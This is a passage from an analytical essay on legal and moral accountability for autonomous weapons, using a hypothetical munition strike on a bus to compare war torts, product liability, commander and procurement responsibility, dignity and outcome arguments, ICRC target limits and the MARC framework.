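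The comparison between the schools changes after the first mistake. One pilot's misidentification of a school is little reason to doubt other pilots, but a classifier's mistake may recur in every copy of the same software, so the army has reason to suspect all of them. Jenks imagines that the commander knows about both mistakes and sends both aircraft out again. He would consider her criminally liable if further unlawful strikes were reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeability should be easier to prove for identical software than for a pilot who has an off day. But the commander learns of the first mistake only if someone investigates the strike and tells her the result.

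Some designs would make a weapon's actions harder to foresee. Jenks describes a weapon that learns new targets while it circles, which an enemy could teach to recognise the wrong things. An army may even want some unpredictability, because unpredictable attacks are harder to counter. Other people will also have set how much risk the system takes before a commander receives it. The Pentagon's advisers expected commanders to make informed choices about using AI, but a commander cannot make an informed choice about a risk setting she has never seen.

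### Paying without a crime

Crootof proposes that states compensate victims. Domestic law distinguishes crimes, which deserve punishment, from torts, which are civil wrongs that require compensation. Crootof wants international law to recognise "war torts" alongside war crimes. Her 2016 proposal covers serious violations of humanitarian law. For autonomous weapons, it would make states strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The state could reduce or avoid payment only by showing that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

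Strict liability affects how often an army uses a weapon as well as how carefully. Suppose an army launches 400 munitions a month and hits two civilian vehicles, killing nine people in each. If the state must pay $200,000 for each death, the bill is $3.6 million a month, or $9,000 per launch. Under a negligence rule, the state would pay nothing if the army had taken reasonable care, and the families would bear the whole loss. Strict liability gives the army a reason to give up launches that it values at less than $9,000 above their ordinary cost.

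$9,000 may be too little to matter to a rich army in the middle of a war. Crootof quotes John Coffee's distinction that tort law "prices, while criminal law prohibits". Tort damages are the wrong response to a commander who knows that villagers are on the bus, and Crootof would keep criminal law for such cases.

A rule that covered only autonomous weapons could also encourage an army to shell the road instead, if it owed no compensation for shelling. The 2022 proposal, as Crootof describes it, avoids this problem by making states pay for harm to civilians from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, whatever weapon they used. The families of the bus passengers would then have a claim even if everyone had taken care. But states have much more reason to reject this wider rule.

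The USS Vincennes case suggests that governments may find it easier to pay compensation than to admit fault. The ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, whereas Kahn and colleagues maintain that the system was right and the crew overrode it. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but never admitted fault. Crootof thinks states might accept liability more readily if it did not carry the stigma of a crime. The families might reasonably want an admission of fault as well as the money.

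### Suing the manufacturer

In civilian life, a person injured by a defective product can often sue its maker without proving carelessness. The claimant normally has to show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused her harm. The defect may be in the manufacture of one item, in the design or in the warnings. One reason for this rule is that a manufacturer can anticipate and guard against some hazards when the public cannot. Crootof also uses this reason to argue for strict liability.

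The bus driver's family would struggle to win a claim even under the civilian rule, because the munition worked as its makers intended and the manual warned that the weapon could not detect who was in a vehicle. Their best argument would be that a weapon that searches for two hours without a link has a defective design. They would have a stronger case if the classifier had learned to identify military buses by their mud.

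American law then adds two obstacles for military products. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, the father of a Marine helicopter co-pilot sued over an escape hatch that opened outwards, so that his son could not push it open under water. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
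- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

If the army asked for a munition without a link, this defence would probably protect the manufacturer. The company could lose the defence if an engineer knew that ordinary buses often matched the profile and told nobody. It is less clear how the first condition applies to a learned classifier, because although the army can specify how accurate the classifier must be, nobody wrote or approved the rule it uses to recognise a bus.

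The other obstacle is immunity for decisions made in combat. The families of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had helped to build the Vincennes's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims. American law preserves the government's immunity from suits over its forces' combat activities in wartime, and the court reasoned that suits against the manufacturers would undermine that immunity. Under this ruling, even a company that had hidden a known defect might escape a suit over deaths in combat. Other countries have their own rules, but a manufacturer anywhere can argue that the military chose where and how to use its product.

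Developers are criminally liable only in unusual cases. A programmer who deliberately designed a weapon to attack civilians could be guilty of a war crime. Bo also raises the possibility of prosecuting programmers or the officials who conduct Article 36 reviews, but a prosecutor would have to link a decision made during programming or review to a strike years later and prove the required state of mind.

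### Blaming whoever is nearest

When it is hard to blame the company, the state or the commander, blame can easily fall on the person at the controls. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because their taking the blame protects the reputation of the machine and the organisation behind it.

Crootof recounts one of Elish's examples, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. The aircraft had stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall alarm stopped when the stall became too extreme for its settings. Each time the pilot responded correctly, the stall eased and the alarm started again, as if he had made a mistake. Recovery should have been fairly easy, but the warning system discouraged the actions that would have saved the people on board.

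The duty officer who confirms the strike on the bus without a picture is in a similar position. Investigators can easily establish who he is, that he was on duty and that he pressed the key at 15.19. It takes more work to find out who decided he did not need a picture, or who praised his unit for quick confirmations. Bo warns that courts may put the blame on operators like him.

Armed forces do not always blame their operators, so an operator may take all the blame or none, depending on who investigates. The American investigation cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody on the Vincennes was publicly punished. Armed forces that judge their own people may have reasons to protect them, and to avoid a trial at which defence lawyers would ask about training and equipment.

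A log of events does not solve this problem. It can prove that the officer had no picture of the situation, which would help him. It can also make matters worse if it records every keypress but none of the earlier decisions about staffing, thresholds and training. Even a complete log provides accountability in Bovens's sense only if a forum uses it to question someone. Hard data on the Vincennes suggested that the airliner was not a threat, as Crootof notes, but this did not lead to anyone answering for the decision to fire.

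### Decisions long before the launch

Conn and Bode proposed in 2025 that decision-makers should be accountable across the whole life cycle of a system, from early research to retirement. This would spread accountability to people who shape an attack without taking part in it. In the bus case, each of them would have a different question to answer:

| Person | Decision | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement official | To buy a munition without a link | Why can nobody recall a weapon that searches for two hours? |
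| Engineer | To define the target by length and heat | How often do ordinary buses match? |
| Legal reviewer | To clear the munition for use | Near which roads, and for how long, would it be lawful? |
| Training officer | To teach two hours as a normal setting | What evidence supports that figure? |
| Commander | To launch at 14.00 | Why this road and this setting? |

People first need to agree on what the life cycle of a military AI system includes. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) observes that technical standards, procurement guides and diplomatic texts use the term "life cycle" differently, and that this affects who is accountable. If the cycle starts when an army buys a product, the engineer who chose the training images is outside it. If it ends when the army puts the product into service, nobody has to answer for a later software update. States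 dropped the references to design and development from the text they adopted in September 2026, so it does little to settle what the cycle includes.

Oversight also has to work at several levels. At the technical level, the munition could record its settings and sensor readings. Among the people working with the technology, someone could be responsible for telling the commander when a requisitioned bus is returned. In government, a body outside the chain of command could inspect the records and ask why the army bought this munition. If any of these is missing, the others lose much of their value, because an inspector has little to examine without records, and records do not change anything if nobody outside the unit sees them.

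A serious objection is that holding more people accountable may weaken the accountability of each. The official can point to the legal reviewer's approval, the reviewer to the engineer's tests, and the engineer to the commander's choice of road. Each of five signatories may feel safe because four others also signed. An inquiry with limited time may also examine all five briefly instead of one properly.

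Making each person answer for a specific task reduces this danger, because the engineer then answers for the tests instead of bearing a fifth of the blame for the strike. It does not ensure that the answers fit together, so someone must also answer for the system as a whole, such as the senior officer who approves it for service. She must have the power to refuse approval, or she would be blamed for failures she could not prevent.

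Geoffrey Corn goes further and proposes "procurement responsibility", which would make officials criminally liable for failures they should have foreseen when they tested and bought a weapon. Jenks considers this a possible solution. Crootof's objection to criminal negligence applies here too. Officials might also respond by commissioning fewer tests so that they would know less. Dismissal, a block on promotion or a public hearing would require less proof than a conviction, and might influence officials' decisions just as much.

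### Where the families could go

Most of these routes depend on someone other than the victims to begin them. The bus driver's family could look to five places, and would have little power in most of them:

| Forum | Who brings the case | What the family could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Court or court martial in the commander's country | Prosecutors there | Some of the facts, if the trial is public |
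| International Criminal Court | Its prosecutor, where the court has jurisdiction | Reparations, but only after a conviction |
| International Court of Justice | The family's own government, if both states accept the court's authority | Whatever their government passes on |
| Civil court | The family | Damages, if no immunity applies |
| The attacking army's claims office | The family | A payment, usually without an admission of fault |

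Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls compensation under the law of war "depersonalized". The claim belongs to the state, whereas in human rights law the injured person can bring the claim and receive the money. A government that wants peace, or does not care about the injured people, can drop or settle the claim without asking them.

Armies sometimes make direct payments to civilians they have harmed. Crootof reports that between 2001 and early 2007 the United States paid about $32 million to civilians it had injured in Afghanistan and Iraq, or to the families of those it had killed. The American statute on foreign claims excludes harm from combat, though officials often found ways around the exclusions. Such payments arrive faster than a court judgment, but the army decides who gets them, and a family it refuses usually has nowhere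 to appeal. States have also set up special bodies to handle claims after particular wars. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, mentions the proposed claims commission for Ukraine and objects that such bodies mainly help victims who have political support.

These limits now affect real people. Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that, until the strike on the school in Minab, the lack of identifiable victims let many people treat warnings about military AI as speculative. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. The International Court of Justice could hear a claim only if the United States accepted its authority, and the reasoning in *Koohi* would be an obstacle to a suit in an American court against the government or its software suppliers. The Pentagon has the fullest record of what went wrong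 and has not published it. The UN fact-finding mission has publicly judged the strike, but it cannot convict anyone or order compensation.

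## Could other principles do the work better?

Suppose a country removed every obstacle that the families in Minab face. Each of its munitions has a named commander who understands the weapon, can call it off over a video link, and must explain every strike to an independent board that can dismiss her. One commander sends her munition to search a road for a requisitioned bus. It selects a bus. She sees soldiers at the windows and lets the attack go ahead, and thirty of them die. She was responsible and in control, and the board will hold her to account.

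Some people would still object. One might object on grounds of human dignity that a machine picked out the soldiers. Another might look at outcomes and think that a different way of fighting would have killed fewer people, or want limits on targets that rule out sending such a weapon after buses at all.

### Killed by a calculation

The philosopher Peter Asaro gave an early statement of the dignity argument in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He holds that individuals and states have a duty, in peace as well as war, not to authorise a machine to start using lethal force by itself. He also finds this duty in existing law, because distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium in 2013, arguing that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not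 have power over human life and death (JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013).

The supposed wrong is in how the killing comes about. A soldier who decides to shoot someone can grasp that a human life is about to end, whereas a munition only compares sensor readings with a profile. Human Rights Watch objects that such algorithms reduce people to data points. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), by Leonard Kahn (not the Kahn of the West Point study), illustrates the intuition with a derelict building full of disease-carrying vermin. Few people would mind if the owner sent in an autonomous robot to kill them, but many would mind if an army sent one to kill people, even if it was as accurate as a soldier, because that seems to treat people as pests.

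Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that this kind of killing also dehumanises the people who carry it out, because it becomes an authorised routine. Better sensors would not resolve either objection, which may be why Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), want campaigners to put dignity first.

The argument from dignity is easier to make about policing than about war. Heyns was discussing law enforcement when he used his strongest words, that force from unmanned systems is an "affront to human dignity", according to *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on an ICRC blog. Police may normally kill only as a last resort, because of what a particular person is doing. The law of war already allows people to be killed as members of a category, since soldiers may kill enemy soldiers for belonging to the enemy's forces.

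### Shells and mines

A standard reply is that older weapons show no more respect. Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, attributes it to Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who point to artillery and cruise missiles. A gun crew that shells a wood does not contemplate the humanity of anyone in it. Kahn adds that opponents have failed to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. Here are some candidates:

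| What might be wrong | Artillery shell | Landmine | Munition in the bus case | Lavender, as its users described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the victim before the strike | Usually true | True | True | Unclear |
| No person picks out the particular victim | Often true | True | True | Formally false |
| A sensor reading or calculation picks out the victim | False | True | True | True |

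The first two would rule out artillery, which hardly anyone wants to ban on these grounds. The last would rule out landmines but not artillery. That isn't an objection to it, since most states have banned anti-personnel landmines, though because of their indiscriminate effects rather than dignity. But it also applies to Lavender, where a human approved the names.

A defender of dignity can accept that result and also object to targeting lists, because an officer who spends only 20 seconds on a name has not considered the person, just as nobody has when a munition selects the target. This makes the principle more demanding than a rule that a human must approve each strike. It is also harder to apply, because somebody has to say how much consideration is enough, and a soldier in a firefight may give his enemy almost none.

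### When dignity favours the machine

Kahn, writing in the collection edited by Lucas and colleagues, accepts that killing by machine may express contempt, but he thinks dignity can sometimes require such killing. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a strategic point. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but the officer also has an autonomous weapon that reliably distinguishes civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if capturing the point would also prevent mass atrocities. He then supposes that the officer could instead send a second company of soldiers, who would probably behave well but would make more mistakes than the weapon. He concludes that the officer must still use the weapon unless something else counts against it.

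Kahn's reasoning depends on a distinction between basic and non-basic dignity. Torture and enslavement violate basic dignity because they damage a person's most fundamental ability to direct their own life. Some other wrongs, including forms of bigotry, violate only non-basic dignity. Kahn treats the failure to protect civilians as a violation of basic dignity and contempt for combatants as a violation of non-basic dignity, and he gives basic dignity almost absolute priority. He admits that the distinction is rough. Someone who thinks that exterminating soldiers like vermin violates their basic dignity could reject his conclusion without disputing any fact about the weapons.

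Kahn's standard for basic respect is more useful for judging the bus case. An attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from civilians, not target civilians, and minimise incidental harm to them. He sums this up by requiring the weapon to act as a responsible combatant would. The munition that hit the bus fails this test, however careful its commander was, because a responsible soldier would have held fire. The four conditions are less decisive. The commander did not target civilians, and she may have reduced the risk to them as far as her objective allowed. The conditions also leave out proportionality, since an attack can minimise civilian harm and still cause excessive harm.

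### Revulsion as a reason

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow tries to avoid settling what dignity is. Societies differ about what counts as mutilating a corpse, but someone who knowingly breaks a society's convention shows real disrespect. Sparrow believes most people already feel that sending a robot to kill profoundly disrespects human life. If they do, an army that sends one shows disrespect, wherever that feeling comes from.

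Dean doubts that the feeling is so widespread. In a 2013 survey, 55 per cent of respondents opposed such weapons, but they were not asked why. In a 2021 survey by Human Rights Watch, 61 per cent opposed them, and about two-thirds of those opponents, or roughly 40 per cent of all respondents, agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill.

Dean argues that even a widespread feeling would be a fairly weak reason. Suppose an enemy believes that copper contaminates the soul and asks its opponents to use bullets without copper. The request deserves some weight if other bullets work equally well, but it is outweighed if copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering. Revulsion at autonomous weapons would likewise be outweighed if the weapons saved many lives. Sparrow also concedes that the feeling may fade as the weapons become familiar, in which case armies could weaken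 the objection by ignoring it for long enough.

### Counting the dead

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2010 that once machines distinguish targets from civilians better than soldiers do, the lives saved may make using the machines permissible, or even obligatory. Heller's comparison of soldiers and machines relies on similar reasoning. The argument is attractive because soldiers have a poor record. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's evidence to the British Parliament, notes that fear and anger often drive atrocities and that machines feel neither.

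The argument's success depends on evidence that would be expensive to collect. Strikes on civilians may be rare, so measuring their rate would take many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a munition hits civilian vehicles in fewer than 1 in 200 launches, an army would need about 600 realistic trials without any such hits. It might have to repeat them after a major software update. The trials would also have to include an opponent who hacks the weapons and deceives their sensors, as enemies do in war. The ICRC gives this interference as a reason why these systems are less reliable in war than in peace.

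A more accurate weapon can also cause more total harm if it is used more often. Suppose human crews would hit a civilian vehicle in 1 of every 100 attacks and could carry out 100 attacks a month. The munition does so in only 1 of 200, but because it is cheap and puts no crew at risk, the army launches 400 a month. The munition would then hit two civilian vehicles a month instead of the crews' one. Enemark makes the same point about whole wars, which might escalate faster if machines set the pace. He also objects to using human failings as the benchmark, because if soldiers began to behave worse, machines could also become worse and still meet it.

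The choice of comparison also matters, because the munition in the bus case might do better than frightened soldiers but worse than a drone with a video link. The ICRC reads the duty of precaution to mean that an army cannot excuse a missing safeguard by saying that its weapon did not allow one. If the army could feasibly have used another weapon that let someone intervene, the law may require it to choose that weapon.

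Even good figures on civilian deaths would leave out what a commander knew. The careful commander killed nine people. A commander who knew that villagers were on the bus would have killed the same number, but that strike would have been murder. The figures would also leave out mercy, as when a soldier spares an enemy whom the law allows him to kill. Enemark thinks machines cannot show such mercy.

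*Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* gives duties priority over outcomes when the two conflict, but it would allow full autonomy in some defensive systems that attack only objects.

### Limits on what the weapon may attack

The ICRC also distinguishes weapons by what they attack. Its December 2025 position paper proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly, as well as those whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. It would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only in places without civilians, and would limit how long, how widely and how often they may strike. In August 2026 the ICRC stressed that it is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, 2026).

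The ICRC's August paper turned part of this into treaty language. One clause would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. Another would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, a limit the July draft in Geneva had dropped.

The main reason for the ban on targeting people is that their legal status can change quickly. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender may look much like one who is about to fire it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since, according to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat it as surrender while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A swarm that cannot recognise surrender might leave no survivors, which could violate the old prohibition on denying quarter. The ICRC also fears that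 police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire such weapons.

Objects that are military by nature are more stable and easier to recognise. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of a submarine, but trucks that soldiers borrow look like the trucks civilians use to flee.

The limit to military objects decides the bus example at 14.00, before anyone dies. A bus is not military by nature, so the commander may not launch a munition with that target profile. To reach this verdict, nobody has to establish what she foresaw, who wrote the software or whether anyone deserves blame. The ban on targeting people does not apply, because the profile described a vehicle. In variations of the case, the limit gives these results:

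| Version | Under the limit | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| The commander took every care and villagers die | Forbidden | Whether anyone deserves blame |
| She knew that villagers would be on the bus | Forbidden | Her guilt for killing them |
| The soldiers are still on the bus | Forbidden | Whether she may attack it with another weapon |
| The profile describes a tank, and a family is sheltering beside it | Allowed | Whether she should have expected the family |
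| A duty officer must approve the strike and does so without looking | The limit does not apply | Whether his approval counts as human intervention |

The third row shows a drawback of the rule: it would forbid some attacks that are lawful today. The ICRC accepts this drawback because states have often banned or restricted weapons that had some lawful uses under the general law.

In the fourth row, the tank's status does not protect people nearby. Enemark gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radar signals and dives into their source. It attacks only radars, within fixed limits of time and area, but apparently cannot abort an attack if people come close. Because of this risk, the ICRC wants to limit where such weapons are used as well as what they target.

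The last row shows a more serious weakness. The proposals cover weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. An army could therefore have a duty officer press a key and claim that its munition is no longer an autonomous weapon. To close that loophole, the treaty would have to distinguish real from nominal intervention, which is what theories of meaningful human control try to do. The limit would also not have protected the school in Minab, which people had approved as a target for cruise missiles.

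The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons also depends on human abilities, because it requires a user who can understand and predict their effects. Only the limits on targets, numbers, places and times can be applied without asking what somebody knew. States have agreed to such limits before. The ban on cluster munitions, for example, exempts a weapon only if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each able to detect and engage a single object.

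### Seventy-five contexts

Other writers would keep the familiar principles and make them more specific. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain*, a paper of October 2025, proposes the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation framework, or MARC. Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, explain how it works. Meerveld is a Dutch air force officer and Lindelauf a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, and both helped to develop it. MARC classifies a use of AI by three features:

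- **Domain:** land, sea, air, space or cyberspace.
- **Activity:** offensive or defensive, each with or without physical force, or service and support.
- **Phase of conflict:** peace, the "grey zone" short of war, or high-intensity warfare.

Five domains, five activities and three phases give 75 contexts, which users can combine when a mission falls into several. A principle such as transparency means different things in different contexts. An underwater vehicle avoiding mines works with noisy data and little time, so its operator needs to see how confident the software is. Satellite operators often have hours or days to avoid a collision, so they can audit the calculation in detail.

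The munition in the bus case falls under offensive physical force in high-intensity warfare, on land or in the air. It would stay in that category with a twenty-minute window or a profile restricted to tanks, so the classification omits the differences that decided whether the passengers lived. Meerveld and Lindelauf do write that ethical and legal standards demand "full human control over weapon systems" in high-intensity combat. Taken literally, that would rule out this munition, but also the gun that defends a ship against missiles.

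They expect officers, engineers, lawyers and ethicists to supply the detail by discussing each context and recording possible courses of action in a shared repository, which they would keep revising. A database of incidents would also help armed forces learn from one another's failures. The database is more promising, because the next commander could read a report on the first returned bus and choose a shorter window. The discussions could easily become a formality, since an army can hold one and record the result without letting it affect the decision to launch.

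MARC is best understood as a way of applying responsibility and accountability, which remain among its principles. *Responsible by Design*, by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), likewise combines context-specific approaches with a requirement that humans make informed decisions.

### Who has to answer when a rule is broken

None of these proposals passes all four tests:

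| Principle | Are its assumptions true? | Does it settle cases? | Does it resist empty formality? | Does it capture the wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Disputed | Only once people agree on what violates dignity | Yes, if someone must really consider the victim | Partly: it explains the objection to killing by calculation |
| Outcomes | Unknown without trials | Yes, given good figures | Only if outsiders can check the figures | Partly: it counts deaths but ignores intentions |
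| Limits on targets | Mostly | Yes, for autonomous weapons | No, unless nominal approval is excluded | Partly: it captures the risk to civilians, not guilt |
| MARC | Yes, since context does matter | Rarely | No | Only as well as the principles it applies |

They also depend on responsible people to different degrees. Asaro's duty falls on individuals and states, who fulfil it by ensuring that humans make the decision to kill. The dignity argument is therefore largely a reason for wanting human control, and it explains why someone might want it even if a machine made fewer mistakes. Applying the outcome principle requires honest records of who died, though not a culprit. The army usually holds those records, so somebody must be able to make it disclose them.

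Limits on targets depend least on finding a responsible person. An inspector with access to a munition's settings could establish that its target profile was forbidden without knowing who used it. Someone must still be held liable for the violation, but under a weapons treaty that can be the state that bought or used the munition, even if the commander did nothing blameworthy.

The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines shows how much such a rule can achieve. The ICRC reports a vast decrease in victims since then, although some military powers refuse to give up their mines before their potential adversaries do. States would be just as reluctant to accept limits on target profiles, and inspectors would find software settings harder to check than stockpiled mines.
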